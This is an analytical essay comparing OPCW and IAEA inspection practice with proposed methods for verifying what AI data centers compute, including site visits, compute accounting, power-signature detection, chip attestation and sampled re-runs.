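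A factory that makes organophosphate pesticides has many of the same features as a nerve agent plant, because the two kinds of chemical are closely related. A German chemist discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936 while looking for new insecticides. Both plants need corrosion-resistant vessels and vapor filters, and the pesticide factory's first-aid room may stock atropine, which doctors use against both kinds of poisoning. A multipurpose plant that makes different products in batches could also produce a weapon precursor in the same vessels between two orders of pesticide. People who contrast AI with older technologies often overlook these similarities when they conclude that weapons plants are recognizable while data centers all look alike.

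Nuclear equipment can similarly serve civilian or weapons purposes. Shielded rooms are used to produce medical isotopes as well as to separate plutonium. Enriching uranium to 4%, a common level for reactor fuel, takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons-grade 90%. An operator can then enrich that uranium further by running it through the same cascade again, without changing the piping.

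Inspectors rely on samples as well as layout. The IAEA routinely takes swipes at enrichment plants, but the OPCW takes samples only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites, so at most chemical plants sampling serves as a deterrent. When the OPCW does sample, company staff collect the sample while the inspectors watch, and two extra inspectors usually join the team to analyze it on or near the site. British companies have to plan for sampling because member states can't refuse it. But at plants that make unscheduled chemicals, inspectors can send a sample to an outside laboratory only if the host government agrees.

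### The particles at Fordow

Inspectors used both kinds of evidence in January 2023 at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant. Iran was enriching uranium there from 5% to as much as 60% in two cascades connected as one set, each with 166 of its advanced IR-6 centrifuges. The IAEA had checked this arrangement in November 2022.

On 21 January inspectors arrived unannounced and found that the cascades were set up in a way "substantially different" from what Iran had declared, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. They took swipe samples the next day. The laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, not far below the 90% usually associated with bombs. The agency told Iran that the particles were inconsistent with the enrichment level Iran had declared and asked where they had come from, according to a CNN report in the Egypt Independent.

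Iran replied that "unintended fluctuations" may have occurred, either when it started enriching uranium to 60% in November or while staff were changing a feed cylinder. In May 2023 the IAEA said that Iran's information was not inconsistent with that explanation, and that the agency had no further questions for the time being.

Inspectors needed both kinds of evidence. They could see from the pipes that Iran had changed something, but they needed the particles to learn that the machines had enriched some uranium far above 60%. The particles did not show how much, and the agency's report gave no sign that Iran was stockpiling it.

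The IAEA cited the episode as proof that it can "detect and report in a timely manner" changes at a nuclear plant, according to The New Arab's *Iran has uranium particles enriched to nearly bomb grade*. This is fair for the pipes, which inspectors noticed on the day they arrived. The question of the particles took about four months to resolve, partly using documents from Iran. But if Iran's account is right, surface samples still contained the particles up to two months after the fluctuation that produced them.

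### A visit to a data center

Officials already inspect some AI chips in person, because the United States wants to know whether exported ones have stayed where their buyers promised to keep them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how officials or accredited auditors could do this well:

1. The company sends the export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery logs and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors.
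2. At the site, inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare the total with the records.
3. They take photographs that carry the time and location.
4. They write a report listing any discrepancies and what the company should do about them.

Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective for confirming where chips are, but also costly and invasive, so they would reserve visits for high-risk exports. American inspectors also lack a good list to check against, because the Bureau of Industry and Security mostly has cumulative shipment figures, which don't show what is in a building today.

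A US criminal case shows how a site visit can fail. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to send restricted servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that the group filled a facility with dummy servers and used heat guns to swap labels and serial numbers before a Commerce Department inspector arrived. The real servers had already gone to China, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of the people they meet, test whether machines work and look for tampering with the labels.

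Inspectors at a nuclear fuel store have an advantage over inspectors at a data center because their detectors respond to the uranium itself, so they don't have to rely on labels. The nearest equivalent for a chip is a test of its built-in key, which a dummy chip would fail.

With such tests, inspectors could establish several things about a data center:

- **The chips.** They could confirm the number, type and identity of the chips, at least for a random sample. They should also know how many chips normally break, because an operator may blame a gap on failures. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, so an operator who reported 3,000 would have some explaining to do, although heavier use could raise the rate.
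- **The network.** The switches and cables show how many chips could work together on one job.
- **Power and cooling.** These limit how many chips the building can run. US officials became suspicious of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, partly because it had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.
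- **Outside connections.** Inspectors can trace the lines that leave the building, including any to another site nearby.
- **The building itself.** Baker and colleagues suggest checking that nobody has built a hidden room for undeclared chips.

These findings hold only for the day of the visit. According to Tom's Hardware, US authorities have found smugglers who removed the chips from servers after an inspection.

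An inspection by video would be cheaper than a visit. An auditor could direct an employee with a camera around the building, ask to see a particular rack, and tell the employee to hold up a code to prove that the video is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit because an operator might replace the live video with AI-generated video.

What the inspectors couldn't learn matters more for most of the rules that governments have proposed:

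- **Which model the chips are running.** Staff can open a screen and show a name, but the operator controls what appears on it.
- **Which data they are using.** Medical images and stolen weapons research arrive over the same cables and sit on the same disks.
- **Whether they are training a model or serving customers.** Fast links don't settle the question, because companies also spread big models over many linked chips to answer requests.
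- **What they did last month.** Nothing an inspector sees in the racks depends on it.

Power readings, logs and network records can help answer some of these questions, but mainly if someone has been collecting them between visits. By the OPCW's standards, a visit that had to establish what the chips were used for would nearly always end in an "uncertainty". Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that inspectors would have to determine whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present, which takes judgment even when the operator hides nothing.

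### No residue

The table sets the three kinds of site beside one another.

| What inspectors examine | Chemical plant | Enrichment plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main equipment | Reactors, especially corrosion-resistant ones | Number and type of centrifuges | Number and type of chips |
| Connections | Pipes, and whether the plant is multipurpose | Pipes within and between cascades | Links between chips and to the outside |
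| Supporting systems | Filters, waste treatment, antidotes | Stations that feed in and draw off the gas | Power and cooling |
| Traces of past activity | Chemical residues in equipment, drains and waste | Uranium particles on surfaces | None that lasts in the hardware |

A data center has a reasonable counterpart for every row except the last. Its equipment is ambiguous, but so are a pesticide factory's vessels and an ordinary centrifuge. The sharper difference is that computing, unlike chemical and nuclear work, leaves no residue after it ends.

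Residues can last for years. In 1993 British government chemists identified breakdown products of sarin in soil from Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq that aircraft had bombed in August 1988. In 2003 the IAEA found highly enriched uranium particles at a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had heavily renovated the building before letting inspectors take samples. But particles found at a site can come from elsewhere. In 2005 the agency said the evidence tended to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts.

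A chip holds a model in working memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and the finished model is stored as a set of files. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which an operator could send out over a 100-gigabit-per-second line in under three minutes. The operator could then overwrite the disks and load something harmless. Five days' notice of an inspection would be more than enough time to do this, whereas a chemical company would have to clean every pipe and drain well enough that laboratory tests found no traces.

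Taking a chip away for analysis wouldn't show what it had been used for either. An H100 used for two months on a forbidden training run would look no different from one used for two months to answer customers' queries. Avellar and Grunewald discuss short-notice requests for the owner to send particular chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which would be a good test of whether the chips were still in the country.

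Timing therefore matters much more at a data center. IAEA inspectors can still find evidence if they arrive late, whereas a chip inspector would have to arrive during the forbidden job. One surprise visit a year, at a random time, would have about a 16% chance of falling within a 60-day run and about a 3% chance of falling within a 12-day run. An inspector who did arrive during the run would see only that the chips were busy.

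A training run leaves evidence in the code, messages and reports of the engineers who work on it, and dozens of people may know about it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies, with wide physical access and permission to read, but not change, the staff's messages and work logs. According to the article, governments could start without waiting for new technology. Inspectors would learn things they can't learn from a tour of the racks, but only if people write them down in places that inspectors can see. This access also goes far beyond anything the OPCW asks of a chemical company.

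### Adding a sign of purpose

Some researchers would instead change the hardware so that inspectors can tell what it is for. One way is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. Answering questions requires little traffic between groups because the answers are short pieces of text, but training a large model across many groups requires a lot because the groups must keep exchanging updates to the whole model.

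An example with invented but plausible figures shows how much more data training must send than ordinary use. If the 128 chips produce 100,000 word fragments a second at 4 bytes each, they send out 0.4 megabytes a second. At that speed, one full exchange of updates for a 2-terabyte model would take 58 days, and a training run normally needs thousands of exchanges. Developers can compress the updates and exchange them less often, so governments would have to set the limit close to what ordinary use requires.

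*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a working interconnect limit that MIRI researchers built on AI chips and tested with honest jobs and with jobs designed to get around it. The limit would suit inspections because a slow link is a physical feature. Inspectors could check the cables and switches, seal them, and look at the seals on the next visit, as they would at a nuclear plant.

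The limit does not affect a run that fits inside one group. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 128 H100s would need about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only three months to perform 10²⁴, the cap in the MIRI draft treaty. The method could help enforce a ban on the largest runs, but a strict treaty would need smaller groups or other checks.

Another way is to create an artificial residue. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short code, or hash, for all the data that enters or leaves a data center. An operator who later had to account for its chips would need to show that its declared jobs match the recorded codes. Like dust on a wall, the codes would remain after the operator deleted the files, but only if the recording equipment was in place before the job started.

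### What mock inspections would need to show

As of late November 2026, no one appears to have published a mock inspection of an AI data center. Inspectors have looked at exported chips to find out where the chips are, not what they do.

Governments have practiced for other inspection systems. In the late 1980s, while negotiating the CWC, they ran trial inspections at chemical plants and reported the results to the other negotiators. Britain and several other members have since practiced challenge inspections with the OPCW, though no country has yet requested a real one, according to the UK government.

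The most useful model may be an exercise that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran at Menzingen in Switzerland. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes an imaginary agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases. The organizers wrote a model protocol, based partly on existing arms control treaties, and worked out how to confirm that objects at the site were not nuclear, including by measuring radiation. They also bought satellite images of the site. A data center inspection would resemble this exercise because the inspectors had to confirm that something was absent and the agreement didn't exist yet.

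Mark Daley, in War on the Rocks, argues for joint tests of monitoring systems, done in short rounds that start with national or unofficial exercises. Each would measure what a system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. His precedent is an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing and testing methods that governments later built into the nuclear test ban treaty. Daley considers that too slow for AI.

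The most demanding inspections may not be possible yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice visits, tests that destroy sample chips, and constant monitoring for deception. The scale's developers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

A first exercise could be much simpler. A company would lend a hall of chips, and a host team would secretly choose whether to run only permitted jobs or to hide a forbidden training run among them. Inspectors would then visit and judge which the team had chosen. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one violation in ten, they would have to catch 29 hidden runs out of 29.

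False alarms would take longer to measure. If inspectors made 200 visits a year to honest companies, as many as the OPCW made in 2024, a 5% false alarm rate would mean ten wrongful accusations a year. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take 299 trials with honest companies and no false alarms. Nobody is likely to run that many full inspections, so the organizers would probably have to test most of the method on recorded data and the rest on live visits.

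A few dummy servers among the real ones would test the physical checks, and the organizers should time those checks. If each chip takes five minutes to check, which is a guess, four inspectors would take about six hours to check the 300 chips needed to expose a large fraud. That is well within the OPCW's 24-hour limit, but the 2,500 chips needed to expose a much smaller fraud would take them 52 hours.

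The exercise should also test whether computing leaves no traces. The hosts would finish a forbidden run, receive five days' notice of an inspection and clean up as well as they could. Forensic specialists would then search the disks, switches, management software and chips. If they regularly found traces that the hosts had missed, ordinary visits would be much more useful than they now seem. If they found nothing, negotiators would know that monitoring equipment has to be in place before the first job runs.

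## Checking what a data center's chips were used for

Chemists can find traces of sarin long after a plant has made it, but a finished computation leaves nothing to sample. The closest substitute is compute accounting, in which inspectors check whether the declared jobs add up to the work the chips did. This resembles the nuclear material balance, except that it tracks operations as well as chips.

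### One month at one site

Take a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of their peak. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations

Inspectors would set the declared jobs against that total. The jobs below are invented.

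| Entry | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Work the chips could do | 103.7 | Number of chips, speed and time |
| One training run | 60 | 500 billion parameters × 20 trillion tokens × 6 |
| Answering customers | 30 | 500 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens × 2 |
| Tests and experiments | 8.5 | Many small jobs added together |
| Unexplained | 5.2 | The remainder |

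Running a model takes about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word fragment). Training takes about six, because it also involves working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes roughly twice as much computing as producing an output (Rahman and Tajdari 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

The unexplained 5% equals a month of computing by 5,000 chips. That would be enough for five training runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, or half of one run at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 19 months of unexplained computing at this rate.

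The least certain number in this calculation is the 40%. If the chips averaged 38% of their peak, the declared jobs would leave no gap, while at 42% the gap would nearly double. Inspectors therefore have to know how fast each declared job should run on those particular chips, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems. Inspectors would look for jobs that ran more slowly than they should have and for chips that drew more power than the declared work required.

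Even a perfect balance would not show whether a data center had followed most rules. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, gives examples of rules that rival governments might agree on, such as using only approved models or banning covert influence campaigns. The 30 × 10²⁴ operations that went to customers could include such a campaign without changing the total. Cankaya concludes that inspectors need evidence about individual jobs as well as totals.

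### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, and the table shows what each would contribute. In principle, any one layer could check everything by itself if it were complete, so several together would back one another up.

| Layer | Evidence it would give | State of development in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Partly on sale, but probably not secure enough between rivals |
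| Network taps | Data that moves between chips | Needs new or adapted devices |
| Sensors outside the chips, with re-runs of declared jobs | Power use, and whether the declared results are reproducible | Analysis methods incomplete |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree with the declaration | Could start soon |
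| National intelligence | Information from human sources, intercepted signals and computer networks | Long established |

All six layers test a declaration that the operator writes, mostly from its own logs. Data center software already records which jobs ran on which chips and for whom, so the logs are inexpensive and available now, but they come from the party being inspected. Baker and colleagues would also have companies declare their models, data, code and intermediate results, using technology that keeps them confidential.

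Inspectors can catch some false entries with common sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of computing for weather simulations. Financial audits could also show whether a company's spending fits the jobs it declares.

### Telling training from service by the power supply

When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Chips that answer customers' questions start and finish at different times, so their power use varies irregularly. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a 2026 review, compares training's power use over hours to that of a large, fairly steady industrial load, because the chips run near full power for days or months.

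Rahman and Tajdari tried to recognize training from readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They ran about 1,400 jobs on nine models of chip, and their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It was even more accurate for training spread over several chips, partly because chips that train together exchange data in a recognizable pattern.

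The software misclassified about 3% of the other work as training. If those errors fell at random across 30-second samples, a chip doing no training would set off a false alarm roughly every 16 minutes, so inspectors would have to judge long stretches of readings. A more basic limit is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering.

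In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 to avoid relying on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen AI models. Training stood out mainly because the chip is electrically quieter while it updates the model than during the rest of training. But the study tested only one chip, and the method needs physical access to the hardware and probably constant monitoring on site.

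A single meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a faint rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. Using five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings from sites without a main training run. The meter needs only two readings a second.

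Even a 1% false alarm rate would mean about three a day at an honest site, so Kimpson and colleagues also developed a test that combines a whole day's recordings. All their power data came from a simulation in which one main job used 90% of the computing power. They have planned a test on measured power but not yet carried it out. At a real site with permission to do some training, the meter would pick up that training too, and inspectors would struggle to tell which job produced the rhythm or how large the job was. Customers' work can also produce a similar rhythm if a company processes it in bulk.

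Disguising training lowered detection in all three studies, to between 43% and 87% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases. But the disguises usually made training slower or less efficient.

These methods would be most useful at a site that had promised not to train at all. At a site approved for one large training run, they would confirm that training took place but not which model the chips trained. Baker and colleagues therefore treat this kind of sorting as a supplement to their six layers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the signatures of training and inference may eventually converge as the two kinds of work become more alike.

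### Chips that sign their own records

A chip could record what it was used for. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which can sign a statement about each job. The statement might say that a particular model came from particular code and data. A second feature, Confidential Computing, keeps data sealed while the chip works on it, so a company and an inspector can run an agreed test without seeing each other's secrets.

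These ideas are partly in use. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK's AI Security Institute used the technology to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Programmers have also published a limited version of the certificates.

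The chip could show more about a computation than any other layer, since it handles the code and data directly. The main limit is trust in the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt existing features partly because Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Manufacturers can repair some flaws with a software update, but hardware flaws usually last as long as the chip. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips the other side's companies designed.

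### Re-running a sample of the work

Cankaya's working paper starts from the premise that rival states won't soon trust the same complex chip. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya would use simple devices to record the evidence and do the complicated checking later, on computers that each side supplies for itself:

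1. Taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers, and turn it into hashes.
2. Both sides store the hashes. The operator keeps the underlying data and writes a list of what each stretch of it was, such as one customer's request and the answer.
3. Inspectors later pick hashes at random.
4. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own building.
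5. Those computers confirm that the data fits the hashes, run the declared job again, and check the job against the treaty's rules.
6. Inspectors receive only a short verdict.

The isolated set would have at least three parts, one trusted by the operator's government, one by the inspectors' and one by a third party. All of them would have to agree before the set released a verdict. Cankaya cites as a precedent an American system called CIVET, which analyzes radiation measurements from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the object passed.

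Random sampling keeps checking manageable. If a fraction *p* of the declared jobs is false and inspectors re-run *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false job is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of declared jobs that is false | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

The number of re-runs needed doesn't grow with the size of the site, so 300 give the same assurance for 1,000 chips as for 100,000. The formula assumes that checking a false job always exposes it. It also covers only recorded work, so Cankaya's design depends on physical security to ensure that all traffic passes through a tap.

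Sampling can also deter a government that wants to stay in the agreement. If each week's audit had a 20% chance of exposing a violation, the audits would have about a 93% chance of exposing one that lasted three months. Cankaya argues that such a government would have to avoid detection every time, since inspectors would need to succeed only once.

Even if an operator reports a computation honestly, re-running it can give a slightly different answer, because chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that varies, and the order affects the rounding errors. Cankaya proposes that operators log the type of chip, the software, the exact model and how many requests the chip processed together, which would let inspectors reproduce the rounding. He has done this for a small model with 4 billion parameters.

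Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique, could one day replace the re-runs. The operator would prove that a computation was correct without showing the inputs. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, a data center chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Such a chip normally does that computation in less than a second.

The design works better for monitoring chips that answer users' questions than chips that train models. Engineers can draw a boundary around a few hundred chips that answer questions and tap the traffic crossing it, because only text and files need to cross. To monitor training, they would have to put the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster links inside it, which costs more. A treaty aimed at dangerous training would therefore need this harder form of monitoring. Cankaya wants the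 equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but he presents the system as a draft and invites engineers to find its mistakes.

In the Oxford design by Harack and colleagues, similar checking would take place in a neutral data center away from the operator's building. One well-guarded center could serve many sites, but companies would have to send it their models and data. Cankaya prefers to keep confidential data in the operator's building, which requires an auditing room at each site, and each room adds a place where secrets could leak.

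### What employees know

Hundreds of people work on a leading model, and some of them know what it is for. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts do not include every engineer who maintains the data centers. Hiding a large violation would require many of the people involved to stay silent.

Under a whistleblower program, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared, so that they could report false entries. Inspectors would regularly meet employees in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Rewards and anonymity would encourage them to speak. In interviews, inspectors would instead look for inconsistencies between the answers of people who may not intend to reveal anything. In both cases, the agreement could limit questions to a narrow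 list, so that staff would not have to discuss unrelated secrets.

These methods can reveal things that no sensor records, such as why a manager ordered a job. How well they work depends on how many people know about the work and how loyal those people are. Automation may also weaken them. Baker and colleagues expect AI development to need fewer people as AI systems do more of the engineering, although builders, maintenance staff and managers would still know something about it.

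National intelligence agencies don't need the other government's cooperation and have often alerted the IAEA to violations. But other countries may doubt what a rival's spies report. Cankaya cites the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

### Guards in place of trusted chips

Some researchers reply that governments needn't wait for better chips if inspectors can stay on site. Cankaya would protect the monitoring equipment with guards, cameras and random inspections, because he doubts that anyone can soon build an unsupervised device that resists tampering by a major power. People would watch who entered the data center, which devices they touched and how the taps were wired. Both sides could examine the simplest parts, such as the glass splitters that copy light from a cable, and take samples to a laboratory. He thinks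 engineers could, in principle, build the system from parts already on sale and install it in weeks or months.

The AI Frontiers proposal for inspectors inside AI companies uses physical access more directly, since inspectors who can read engineers' messages could learn a job's purpose without decoding any traffic.

Physical access removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, but not for the rest of the technology. A guard can confirm that nobody has touched a tap, but someone still has to build the tap and the software that re-runs the jobs. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built the fixed hardware version of a filter that would strip hidden signals from network traffic, and researchers don't know exactly what mix of data crosses a data center's boundary. Guards are also expensive. It is easy to imagine a permanent team at each of 20 very large sites, but hard to imagine one at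 every site on the MIRI draft's register, which has a threshold of 16 chips.

### A trial at a working site

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs first, then tests by skilled attackers, and mass production only after that. A useful pilot would take place at a commercial data center with paying customers, because laboratory jobs are much tidier than real ones. It could run like this:

1. A cloud company sets aside a hall of 10,000 chips for three months and keeps using it for normal business, including at least one training run. Only customers who agree take part.
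2. Engineers install a power meter, network taps and a small auditing room.
3. The company declares every job and stores the data behind it.
4. An independent team adds undeclared jobs of several sizes on dates that it keeps secret.
5. Each week, inspectors report how much work they can't explain and which declared jobs they couldn't reproduce.
6. The independent team then reveals what it added.

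The re-runs should show how often honest jobs fail the check. If technical faults made one honest job in a thousand fail, a sample of 300 jobs would contain at least one such failure in 26% of audits. Inspectors couldn't treat every failure as cheating, so the two sides would need to agree on how to trace the cause of a failure.

The accounts should show how much the unexplained share varies when nobody is cheating. As with plutonium, a gap must be about 3.3 times the usual error for inspectors to catch it reliably. To expose a 5% gap, they would need an error of no more than about 1.5%. To expose a 10²⁴-operation run within a month at a site of 100,000 chips, a gap of about 1%, they would need an error of about 0.3%.

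Three months would give only about twelve weekly figures, so the organizers should repeat the trial in other halls before relying on the estimate. If the error stayed above 1.5%, the account couldn't reliably detect even a 5% gap, and an agreement would have to depend on taps, re-runs and staff.

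## Finding sites that were not declared

Power meters, logs and re-runs work only at listed data centers. A developer who expected to fail those checks could build an undeclared one while honest competitors accepted inspections. For such cases, the chemical system has challenge inspections and the nuclear system has special inspections.

### The challenge inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives every member the right to request an inspection of any location in another member's territory, declared or not, to settle a question about compliance. The request must state the country to be inspected, the type of site and the reasons for suspicion. Citizens of the requesting and inspected countries may not serve on the inspection team.

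The accused government has no right to refuse the inspection. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it, and the Council has 12 hours to do so. At least 31 of its 41 member governments, or three-quarters, would have to agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

The timetable is in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex. The table gives the treaty's deadlines in hours after the inspection team arrives in the country.

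| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The OPCW tells the host government which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the accuser's boundary for the site or proposes another |
| 36 | The host has brought the team to the boundary |
| 108 | The host lets the team inside |

The accuser draws the boundary of the area to be inspected, called the requested perimeter. It must be at least 10 meters outside any building and must not cut through a security fence. The host may propose a larger boundary that contains all of it. While the two sides negotiate, inspectors can watch the exits, check departing trucks, and take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the boundary. If the sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's boundary is used, but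 the host must give the inspectors access to everything inside the requested perimeter. The host may cover or remove sensitive items that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

A determined host can therefore keep inspectors out of the buildings for five days after learning which site they want to see, which is as long as the notice for a routine visit to a plant that makes unscheduled chemicals.

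Chemical residues would survive the five-day delay, but that would be enough time to remove nearly everything from a hidden data center. A site with 1,000 H100s has 125 servers weighing about 130 kg each, or 16 tonnes, which would fit on one or two trucks. The host wouldn't have to start logging vehicles until 24 hours after the warning. The treaty also exempts departing people and their private cars from searches, so someone could carry out a finished model on a disk in their pocket. But moving 100,000 chips would mean moving 12,500 servers, and the transformers and cooling plant would stay behind.

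A compute treaty could make up for some of this by making it a violation to own a large undeclared cluster, as the MIRI draft treaty would. Inspectors would then only have to find the chips, not work out what they had computed.

### A power that nobody has used

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, and none appears to have done so since. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty without requesting such an inspection. Accusers may fear that they would have to reveal their sources, that the accused would retaliate, or that inspectors would find nothing and appear to clear a guilty government.

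The lack of use of challenge inspections has made members careless about preparing for them. Members must tell the OPCW where inspectors can enter their country, but by May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not done so, and 107 had no record of which radio frequencies an inspection team could use. The OPCW's staff train for challenge inspections every year, but they would have to settle such details after the time limit had started to run.

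Governments have preferred milder procedures. In June 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used Article IX to ask Sudan about alleged chemical attacks in its civil war, and Sudan answered in writing. In March 2026 the head of the OPCW said that, without a request from a member, its staff had no authority to act in such a case and could only monitor events (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

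*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. An inspection would have tested the procedure in the clearest case available. But the Syrian government had years of practice misleading inspectors and would have had up to five days to prepare.

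The MIRI draft cites challenge inspections as a precedent. Governments have agreed by treaty to accept these inspections, but there is no record of how a government behaves when inspectors arrive. The voting rule would also fail to block any request in an agreement run by two countries, because the treaty excludes both the accuser and the accused from the vote. If the United States accused China, nobody would be left to vote.

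### Iraq, North Korea and the IAEA's wider powers

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same grounds. The inspectors went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and they accounted for all of that material.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors anywhere. In June, a team acting on intelligence from governments asked to enter a military base at Abu Ghraib. Guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by the time they got in, the equipment they were looking for was gone. A few days later, near Fallujah, soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the huge magnets that Iraq had used to enrich uranium. Iraq admitted to its enrichment program in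 July.

The agency already had one tool for such cases. Under the model safeguards agreement, it can ask for a special inspection if a government's reports and explanations, together with routine visits, don't give it enough information. Its Board of Governors confirmed in 1992 that these inspections could include places the government had not declared.

North Korea was the first real test. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's samples indicated it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to hold the waste. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. The Board gave North Korea a month to comply, but on 12 March the country announced it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision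 in June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor. The IAEA never carried out the special inspection, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The agency has hardly used special inspections since. It did not request one in Syria after June 2008, when the government refused further visits related to a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed. A request is an open accusation, so the agency prefers to negotiate. Rockwood and colleagues want it to present safeguards as a partnership, and want its staff and members to rebut baseless claims that it lacks the right to look for undeclared activity.

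The more successful answer was the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. It turned questions about undeclared activity into routine work, and governments that accept it must report much more:

- every building on a nuclear site, including those with no nuclear material
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material
- factories that make items such as centrifuge parts
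- uranium mines
- exports of specialized nuclear equipment, every three months
- plans for the next ten years

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on a nuclear site and want to see another building there. A visit to Tuwaitha under these rules could have included the building across the road. Inspectors need a reason for complementary access, connected with the declarations or with a question the government hasn't answered. If the government can't let them into a place outside its declared sites, it must try to satisfy them in another way.

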